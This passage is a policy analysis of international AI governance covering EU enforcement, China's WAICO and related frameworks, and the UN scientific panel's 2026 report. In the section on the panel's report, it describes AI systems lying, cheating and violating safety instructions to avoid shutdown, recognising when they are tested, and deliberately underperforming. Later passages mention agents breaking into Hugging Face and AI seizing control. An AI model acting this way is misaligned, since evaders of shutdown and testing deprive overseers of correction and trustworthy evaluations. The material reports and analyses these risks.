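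Frontier models are in some respects well suited to this. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and offers much the same model in many countries. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities before a European release, users in Brazil and Kenya benefit too. To protect the weights from theft, it must also secure them everywhere, not only in Europe. But the developer can easily vary filters, terms of use and release dates by country.

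The main American developers that signed the Code now have to maintain a safety framework and show it to the AI Office. These frameworks are the most visible sign of the EU's influence, but they are poor evidence that it changed companies' behaviour, because the Code's drafters adopted much of what leading companies already did. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to write theirs, more than a year before the Code existed. Meta published one and still refused to sign the Code. The EU did make the practice harder to abandon. A company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor overtakes it, but in Europe it would still have to meet the underlying legal duty.

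Laws elsewhere also have mixed origins. A California law of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. These requirements closely resemble the Code's. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also attaches safety duties to the amount of training computation. Both laws take their threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, from the American executive order of October 2023. Legislators in California and South Korea could draw on the US federal government and the companies as well as on the EU. California did not copy the EU's strongest powers, which are to test a model and take it off the market.

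#### American pressure

Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The Commission sent its requests in August despite this pressure. It is too early to tell whether the pressure will affect the decision on proceedings or the size of any fine.

The US government can also limit what the Commission can inspect. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, The New Indian Express reported, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The Commission's power to demand access does not help much if a company would break American law by granting it.

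#### The Omnibus

Critics who doubt that Europe sets the world's rules can also point to the Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed parts of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which include frontier models. But it makes the AI Act as a whole a less convincing model for other countries, because the EU has found parts of it difficult to apply on time. The EU also shelved a plan for separate liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible for harm.

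#### Models withheld from Europe

A company can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the European market. In 2024, Meta did not license its Llama 3.2 image-processing models to companies based in the EU, and it did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable, but its main dispute then was over the use of personal data for training, so these cases are weak evidence of how companies respond to the rules on systemic risk.

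A company that withholds a model from Europe loses revenue there, and Europeans lose the use of the model. They are still exposed to the danger, since criminals abroad can use the model against them. In such cases the EU's influence depends on how much the company wants to sell in its market, and a company that makes most of its money from American businesses or the Pentagon may decide that it can do without Europe for a while.

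#### Few European developers

Mistral is the only European company usually counted among the leading developers of general-purpose models. Sceptical members of the European Parliament pointed this out in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), after von der Leyen proposed talks with the main laboratories on the pace of development. Virkkunen wants Europe to build its own models faster to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones.

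If Europe had more developers of frontier models, the Commission could recruit from a larger pool of experts and reach more companies without a foreign government's consent. It would not necessarily regulate more strictly. France and Germany resisted binding rules for these models in 2023 partly to protect their own start-ups, and a larger European industry would have more influence on the next revision of the law.

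EU rules therefore have the most effect worldwide where a company has to do something only once, such as testing a model or securing its weights. They do much less to share information worldwide, because companies send their incident and model reports to the AI Office, which must protect confidential material in them. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta may get a safer model because of the Code, but neither it nor the UN has a right to see the evidence in those reports.

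## China's own programme for global AI governance, 2023 to September 2026

In July 2026 Kenya and Indonesia became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had designed largely for developing countries. China had prepared for it with three texts, the first published two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

### Three texts, 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The US Department of Commerce had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China the day before.

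The Initiative is a short statement of principles. On safety, the Chinese government asks states to assess AI systems by level of risk, keep AI under human control, and stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it. It also asks the major powers to be careful with military AI. Much of the rest is about relations between strong and weak states. China says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or political system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back, and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls. It wants governments to discuss, within the UN, an international institution to govern AI. China (2025) submitted the same text to a UN commission on science and technology two years later, so the Initiative was still its official position.

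The Shanghai Declaration followed in July 2024, three days after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity building. Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, announced it at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and political meeting in the city, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The declaration called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, a firmer position than the Initiative's call for discussions within the UN framework. Its passage on safety concentrates on data security, privacy and misuse by criminals, and has less on severe risks than the text China signed at Bletchley.

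The third text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, came out at the same conference on 26 July 2025. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a translation of the full text, describes AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. Most of the plan's thirteen points are about building and using AI: computing infrastructure, data, energy, open-source software, and applications in industry and government. One point, on safety, calls for systems to test AI for risks, for countries to share information about threats, and for emergency responses. This brought incident reporting, the third of the five degrees of coordination, into the Chinese programme, but only as a recommendation. The plan has no verification scheme or binding limits.

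The conference issued the declaration and the action plan, so neither commits the foreign governments that attended. The timing of the action plan was competitive, because the White House had published its own AI plan three days earlier, which called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

### How China founded WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in his speech at the 2025 conference. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and that the proposal offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. That autumn, after Xi had raised the idea again at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that details were still sparse. By June 2026 the government was preparing to open the organisation,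 according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech. The General Assembly had taken almost as long to settle how its scientific panel and dialogue would work after leaders had agreed to create them. China could move faster because it needed consent only from governments that wanted to join.

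China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair". According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. Any state may join. The published accounts do not explain how the Council votes, who funds the organisation or who appoints its head. These rules will largely determine how much control China has as host.

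WAICO has three priorities, according to SESEC:

- capacity building, through training, joint research and technical cooperation
- matching countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them
- supporting the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body that links post-Soviet communications ministries, also lists harmonising technical standards and making different systems work together. This could matter more than the training, because a country that adopts a supplier's technical standards will find it easier to keep buying from that supplier.

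### Who joined

Eight more countries signed within weeks. SESEC lists the first 37 members.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
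| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Some press reports give 28 because they count only the countries that joined China on the first day, excluding China itself. One is Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*, which covers the Commission's denial that China had officially invited it to join.

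No EU member has joined, nor have the United States, Britain, Japan, India or South Korea. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people. This overstates their share of the population, which is about two-fifths.

Several members, such as Russia, Iran and Myanmar, are under heavy Western sanctions and have few other partners for advanced technology. But not all members are opponents of the United States. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa were among the first sponsors of the American resolution on AI in 2024. Their governments seem to accept help with AI from whoever offers it, and joining WAICO does not stop them from working with the United States or the European Union.

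WAICO was still being set up in the autumn. The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), approved the agreement on 6 November (NPC Standing Committee, 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*). Three days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman said China was the first member to ratify it and would now work on getting the organisation running (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). He said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, and did not mention frontier models.

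### WAICO and the United Nations

WAICO is not a UN agency. Its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to support the UN's work, but the General Assembly did not create it and does not control its budget.

Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The remark is friendly but gives WAICO no role in the UN system. The UN's news report of the speech, carried in Global Issues' *Guterres*, does not mention WAICO and concentrates on UN projects. Guterres said more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on capacity building. He also asked governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management.

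That network overlaps considerably with WAICO's first priority. A health ministry that wants to train its staff could turn to either the network or WAICO. China supports both, so it can say that it strengthens the UN, but it has more influence over WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. If developing countries get most of their practical help from WAICO, the UN will be less able to offer such help as an incentive to accept common rules.

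### Does the founding agreement cover frontier safety?

Safety is among WAICO's general aims. SESEC mentions reducing risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", wording close to that of the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. But the foreign ministry, SESEC and RCC do not mention any duty to test a model before release, report an incident or admit inspectors. China would have had good reason to publicise such a duty, so the agreement probably contains none.

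Unlike the IAEA, WAICO therefore appears to offer help without asking for inspections in return. Inspections would cover few frontier developers anyway, because China is the only member with companies near the frontier. The Chinese government can regulate those companies without an international organisation.

The Council could still set up a working group on testing or incidents. This would be useful to its members, because many will run downloadable Chinese models in public services and few can evaluate the models on their own.

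### Rules and promises at home

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it when discussing problems ranging from data leaks to threats to Communist Party rule. A Chinese promise of "AI safety" can therefore refer to very different things.

China's binding rules mostly cover services for the public. Companies must register and pass a security assessment, and since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general clause on AI, which covers both support for research and risk monitoring.

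To pass the assessment, a company tests its model against long lists of questions, including ones the model must refuse to answer. The first category of forbidden content is political. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites research from July 2026 that found political requirements increasingly built into China's technical standards for generative AI. A model can pass such a test and still help someone attack a power grid. But the system gives the state an established procedure for examining models before release, and regulators could add tests for dangerous abilities. The European Commission has had to build this capacity from nothing.

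In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an institute under the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, and study the risks of advanced systems. Companies renewed the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025 with slightly more on frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

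### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The 2025 commitments were made under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presented in Paris that February as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has no legal power over developers.

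The association gives foreign institutes somebody to talk to, and some of its members do serious technical work. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, judged that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Carnegie also thought the leadership's more immediate interest in economic growth might limit how much the association could do about catastrophic risk.

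The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is the best example of that technical work. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and the results of its first evaluations. The framework sets a yellow line for each danger, as an early warning, and a red line that no model should cross. The researchers tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. They found that no model crossed a red line, but several crossed a yellow one. The lines are capability thresholds of the kind the ministers in Seoul had wanted, but the laboratory cannot impose them on other developers.

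### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

A government technical committee for cybersecurity standards publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the closest thing China has to an official catalogue of AI risks. The framework is non-binding guidance for companies, but its drafters influence the standards that regulators later use.

In version 1.0, from September 2024, the committee divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed data or models that nobody can explain, and those that arise from its use. It placed loss of control near the end, among ethical risks, but warned that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The remedy it proposed was modest, mainly emergency controls for AI in important sectors. The committee also listed misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk.

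In version 2.0, a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles, under which humans should keep the final say over AI systems and be able to interrupt them in extreme cases. The committee also proposed grading risks on a five-level scale, according to how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The higher levels could in principle trigger stricter duties, but the committee did not define a level at which a developer must stop.

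Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the authorities revised the risk classification and recommended better technical safeguards, but gives no detail on loss of control. Other statements from around that time suggest growing official concern. On 10 September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control".

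Between 2024 and 2026, loss of control went from being a remote possibility in a technical list to a subject that the foreign ministry addressed. The legal duties of Chinese developers changed much less. EU law requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess loss of control, but China's guideline on the risk is not legally binding.

### What Beijing consistently asks for

Three positions recur in nearly all these texts, and Chinese diplomats repeated them at the Security Council in September 2026.

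#### The UN as the main channel

China has said since 2024 that the UN should play the main role in AI governance. Guo repeated this to reporters in September 2026, saying that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone. The position also suits China, which has strong influence at the UN but belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. WAICO is an exception to this position, although Beijing presents it as help for the UN.

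#### An equal right to develop AI

This could block some limits on frontier AI but not others. A rule that reserved the largest training runs for countries already doing them would clearly violate it. A capability threshold that applied to everyone would be formally equal, but it would preserve the American lead if China were behind when it took effect. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably ask for something in return, such as access to chips or the most capable models.

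#### No exclusive groups or export controls

China regards American restrictions on chips and models as a failure of AI governance. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises Beijing's argument that the restrictions are an attempt to preserve "technological hegemony" and that WAICO is the open alternative. Washington defends the controls on security grounds, mainly because the chips can also serve the Chinese military. The dispute affects safety because many verification proposals rely on tracking advanced chips, and a government that regards chip controls as hostile will suspect a tracking scheme too. However, a state can record where chips are without stopping anyone from buying them.

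### Reading the programme as concern about catastrophe

Some observers think Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously. Their best evidence comes from documents and research intended at least partly for Chinese engineers. The cybersecurity committee wrote about AI systems seizing control, which the General Assembly's two resolutions did not mention. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks and that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. The Party also has reason to fear a technology that might escape its control, because it values control so highly.

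There are some signs of this in practice. Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold, which suggests that a Beijing organisation could publish unwelcome findings. In September it reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had been released in stages, which is a recognised safety measure, though a company may also do this for commercial reasons. Concordia AI is well informed but not neutral, since it advises Chinese institutions on safety and helped to write the Shanghai laboratory's framework.

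The weakness of this reading is that little of the concern has required anyone to give anything up. The committee published version 1.0 in both Chinese and English and linked it to Xi's Initiative, so it also served partly as diplomacy. Companies that ignored their promises faced no known penalty.

### Reading it as a bid for influence and chips

The other reading is that China uses governance to win friends, customers and relief from chip controls. The design of WAICO is the best evidence for this. Two of its three priorities concern the spread of AI, and the second is close to trade promotion. At the 2026 conference, China offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute calls the conference a "shopfront"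 for Chinese products and ideas about governance. HRIC goes further and sees an attempt by the Party to shape AI rules worldwide.

The argument about influence is stronger than the one about chips. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. None of them belongs to WAICO, whose members can object to export controls but cannot lift them. China's need for relief may also be shrinking. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues for the Asia Society, found that the shortage of computing power was real but that Chinese companies were adapting to it.

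China can want influence and still be sincere about safety. The White House also promotes exports of American AI as help for foreign governments, and American institutes still test models for dangerous abilities. The two motives can also belong to different parts of the Chinese state. Diplomats who want votes in the General Assembly designed most of the international programme, while technical officials and researchers wrote the framework. On the record up to September 2026, the diplomats had produced an organisation with a treaty, and the technical officials and researchers had produced mainly guidance.

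### Observations that would tell the readings apart

More speeches about human control, or more members of WAICO, would fit both readings equally well. Other developments would be more informative.

| Development to watch | If concern about catastrophe dominates | If influence and chips dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Regulators require tests for weapons and loss of control, including for models used only inside a company | Binding rules stay focused on content for the public |
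| Downloadable models | Authorities stop a leading company from publishing the weights of a model that fails a test | Publication continues because it wins users abroad |
| Exchange of test results | China offers some without conditions | China makes every exchange depend on export controls |
| WAICO's first programmes | Some money and staff go to testing and incidents | Nearly all go to training, standards and Chinese systems |
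| Verification | China negotiates practical details and accepts checks on its own data centres | China supports the principle and objects to each method |

Some of these tests can mislead. Stricter checks before release might serve censorship, so it matters which abilities the regulators test for. China might refuse to admit inspectors because it fears espionage, and the United States might well refuse too. A Chinese request for chips in return for a limit on training would fit either reading, since China could fear the technology and also not want to fall behind.

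Downloadable models offer the clearest test of whether Beijing will give up influence for the sake of safety, because they are among China's most effective means of winning users in other countries. Beijing would be making that sacrifice if it stopped Alibaba or DeepSeek from publishing a popular model because it could help people build biological weapons.

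## The UN scientific panel and the first Global Dialogue, August 2025 to July 2026

The UN opened the Global Dialogue, a new forum, in Geneva ten days before 29 governments founded WAICO in Shanghai. The Dialogue and the Scientific Panel that reports to it both originated in the advisory report and the Compact of 2024, but neither had terms of reference until the General Assembly set them in August 2025.

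### Resolution 79/325, clause by clause

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Spain and Costa Rica guided the negotiations, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August.

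| Clause | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1 | The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research in one report a year, and in shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and update the Assembly up to twice a year. |
| 2 | Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. |
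| 3 | The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. |
| 4 | The Dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss seven themes, beginning with safe, secure and trustworthy AI. |
| 5 | It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. |
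| 6 | After an informal launch in 2025, it meets in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. |
| 7 | Two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, choose the main topics and write a summary. |
| 8 | The co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. |
| 9 | UN agencies should consider the work of both bodies in their capacity building. |
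| 10 | The UN Secretariat supports both bodies from existing resources. |
| 11 | States, companies and foundations may contribute money, and the contributions must be public. |
| 12 | The Assembly may decide whether both bodies continue when it reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session. |

Clause 1 sets the most important limits on the panel. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its members review existing research. They do not test models and have no right to demand data from companies or governments.

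The conflict-of-interest rule is broad, but it does not exclude candidates who disclose a conflict, and it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Clause 11 sets stricter rules for donors than clause 2 sets for members.

Because the Assembly provided no new money, the panel depends on gifts. It thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, but not those of the United States or China, for making its first report possible. It also thanked one private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund.

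### The exclusion of military AI

The preamble restricts both bodies to civilian AI, and negotiators tightened this restriction over successive drafts. In the second revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The third draft applied it to the resolution, and the fourth, of 17 July 2025, extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly kept that wording.

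The two AI resolutions of 2024 had also left out military uses, but this exclusion restricts what scientists may examine. The panel took it to mean that its mandate excludes even malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they concern the military. It may examine whether a model would help a criminal group make a pathogen, but not whether the same model would help an army do so.

### The American objections

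The United States did not force a vote on resolution 79/325, although at the same meeting it was willing to cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Its position on AI had hardened a month later, in September 2025, when Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology.

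Guterres proposed 40 members for the panel on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. He chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and two were American. Such appointments can pass without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote and objected strongly to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

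The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. No EU member voted against or abstained, but some of the 27 may not have voted. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, the United Nations reported.

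The panel cannot even make recommendations, so "centralised control" describes it poorly. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what comes next. Under clause 8, governments will try to agree on priorities in 2027, and a shared body of findings would make it harder for any of them to argue that there is nothing to agree on. A government that wants no global rules therefore has some reason to resist at the first step, but doing so gives it less influence over findings that other governments will use anyway.

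### How the panel wrote its first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Its members had elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa told reporters that the report took about a month and a half to write and that its figures run to May, according to the UN transcript *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*.

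She called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", but the panel describes the United Nations report as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point. A given sentence in the report is therefore not proof that both Chinese and American members accept it.

### Capabilities: firm on the trend, less so on its meaning

The panel supports its claim of rapid progress mainly with test scores:

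- On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.
- On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, it rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent.
- On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

The panel also uses two measures that combine many tasks. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which merges about 40 tests into one scale, rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. The panel concludes from these measures that progress has not slowed and is "potentially accelerating".

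It draws less certain conclusions about what the scores mean outside the tests. A model may have memorised published answers during training, and a test on which every leading model scores almost perfectly is no longer useful for ranking them. Performance also depends on the length of the job. In one set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers on jobs of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour jobs.

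### Developers assess their own models

According to the panel, frontier AI companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and they set the risk thresholds at which they restrict a release, without standardised tests or outside verification. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, go through independent assessment. Some laws require disclosure, but the panel judges that assurance of safety still "largely depends on developer goodwill".

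The panel cites the International AI Safety Report and the companies' own documents for this finding. These are suitable sources for how companies set their thresholds, but they cannot show whether the thresholds are adequate.

The panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model has the same limitation. The model found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, provides some outside confirmation. Its engineers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel could use that evidence only because Mozilla, which had early access to the model, chose to publish it.

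### Deception in tests

The panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other systems about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. It says that researchers increasingly observe this in practice, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It cites a survey of examples from 2024 as evidence that models have lied and cheated to avoid shutdown.

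The panel also finds that models may recognise when someone is testing them. It relies on a 2025 study, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. Together, the two abilities would let a model hide a dangerous skill during a safety test. The panel writes that models could do this on a person's instructions or by their own choice.

There is better evidence that a dishonest developer could make a model underperform on tests than that a model would decide to do so itself. In the study that the panel cites on deliberate underperformance, researchers prompted or trained the models to do badly on selected questions. This shows that a model can hide an ability, but not that it would do so unprompted. The panel's wording partly reflects this difference, because it states the capability as a fact and the consequence as something that "could" happen. The possibility of a developer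 doing this is enough to concern a regulator, since a good result would no longer prove that a model is safe.

### Catastrophic harm

The panel writes that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it does not estimate how likely these are. The two main routes it describes are misuse by people with little expertise and loss of control over autonomous systems.

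Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, the gravest case of misuse, but the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the danger.

It is more definite about control. It states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. Its references for this include *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper from 2015 about designing systems that accept correction. That paper shows that the problem is hard, but it is too old to show that the problem is still unsolved. The growing number of agents that disobey is better evidence of that.

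Bengio went further in a press release from the United Nations (2026), saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. This is his statement and not a finding of the panel. The lack of a guarantee also does not indicate how likely such harm is, since science cannot guarantee the safety of many things that people accept.

### The evidence dilemma

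The panel uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of when to regulate AI. Governments need evidence before they make costly rules, because early rules may target the wrong danger. But AI develops so fast that proof of a danger may arrive too late to prevent it, and the harm may be irreversible.

The panel's figures on hacking illustrate this. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known security flaws in real software, across 1,507 tasks. The best models succeeded in 22.6 per cent of them in 2025 and 83.1 per cent in 2026. A government would have struggled to justify strict controls to its own companies when the score was 22.6 per cent, but the rise to 83.1 per cent came within a year, which is less time than most parliaments need to pass a law.

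The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three ways to shorten the delay. Evaluators can test models on realistic tasks instead of written questions, though these tasks cost more to build. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can do this with closed models only if the developer gives them deeper access. Developers and governments can also track how a model behaves after release and collect incident reports, though this works badly for models that people download and run themselves. The panel has no power to obtain the money or access that these methods need.

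Guterres drew the practical conclusion himself. His message to governments was "do not wait", as UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported.

The panel faces the same timing problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks after the report came out, and the next annual report is due in 2027. The panel could respond to such an event with a thematic brief, which it can issue at any time. But its examples of subjects for future briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets, and none is mainly about frontier models escaping control.

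### Why it made no recommendations

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving recommendations out makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Both expected governments to draw the policy conclusions in Geneva.

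The panel did not always keep to this division. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Neither statement is radical, but an American official who suspects the panel of preparing the ground for global governance could cite both as evidence.

### Is the panel independent?

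Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that independence is what makes the panel valuable, but that the panel had not explained how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

The panel says that, as safeguards, its members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. But Guterres selected the members, and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Publishing the members' declarations of interest would be an easy way to answer part of the criticism, but a tension would remain. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes it: governments trust bodies that respond to their priorities, while scientists have to be free to report what governments do not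 want to hear.

### Does it duplicate the International AI Safety Report?

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition had appeared five months earlier. More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. A critic can fairly ask what governments gain from a second assessment with fewer authors, less time and one of the same leaders.

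The two reports overlap heavily on frontier risk. The panel cites the earlier report for its finding on developer goodwill, the evidence dilemma and its account of AI systems whose behaviour diverges from human goals. An official who had read the February report would probably have learned little about deception or loss of control from the panel's July report. Because the panel drew on the earlier report, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

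The panel answers in its report that other assessments are limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. The point about continuity is weaker than it looks, because the International AI Safety Report has come out every year since 2024, and the Assembly could end the panel's mandate in its 2027–28 session, before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

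A better argument for the panel is that it includes nationals of Ethiopia, Senegal and Burkina Faso and covers subjects that a report on the safety of general-purpose models has less reason to include. One example is machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Health ministries in the region need to know about its errors before they buy medical chatbots, because it has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

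For a government concerned mainly with frontier models, the panel added an audience and a UN mandate but little evidence. It did not extend the evidence's reach to the United States, which had declined to back the Safety Report's second edition and voted against appointing the panel.

### Geneva, 6 and 7 July

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue. According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening session, the Estonian ambassador welcomed nearly 4,000 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. He said the aim was to understand differences and find areas of convergence, not to eliminate the differences.

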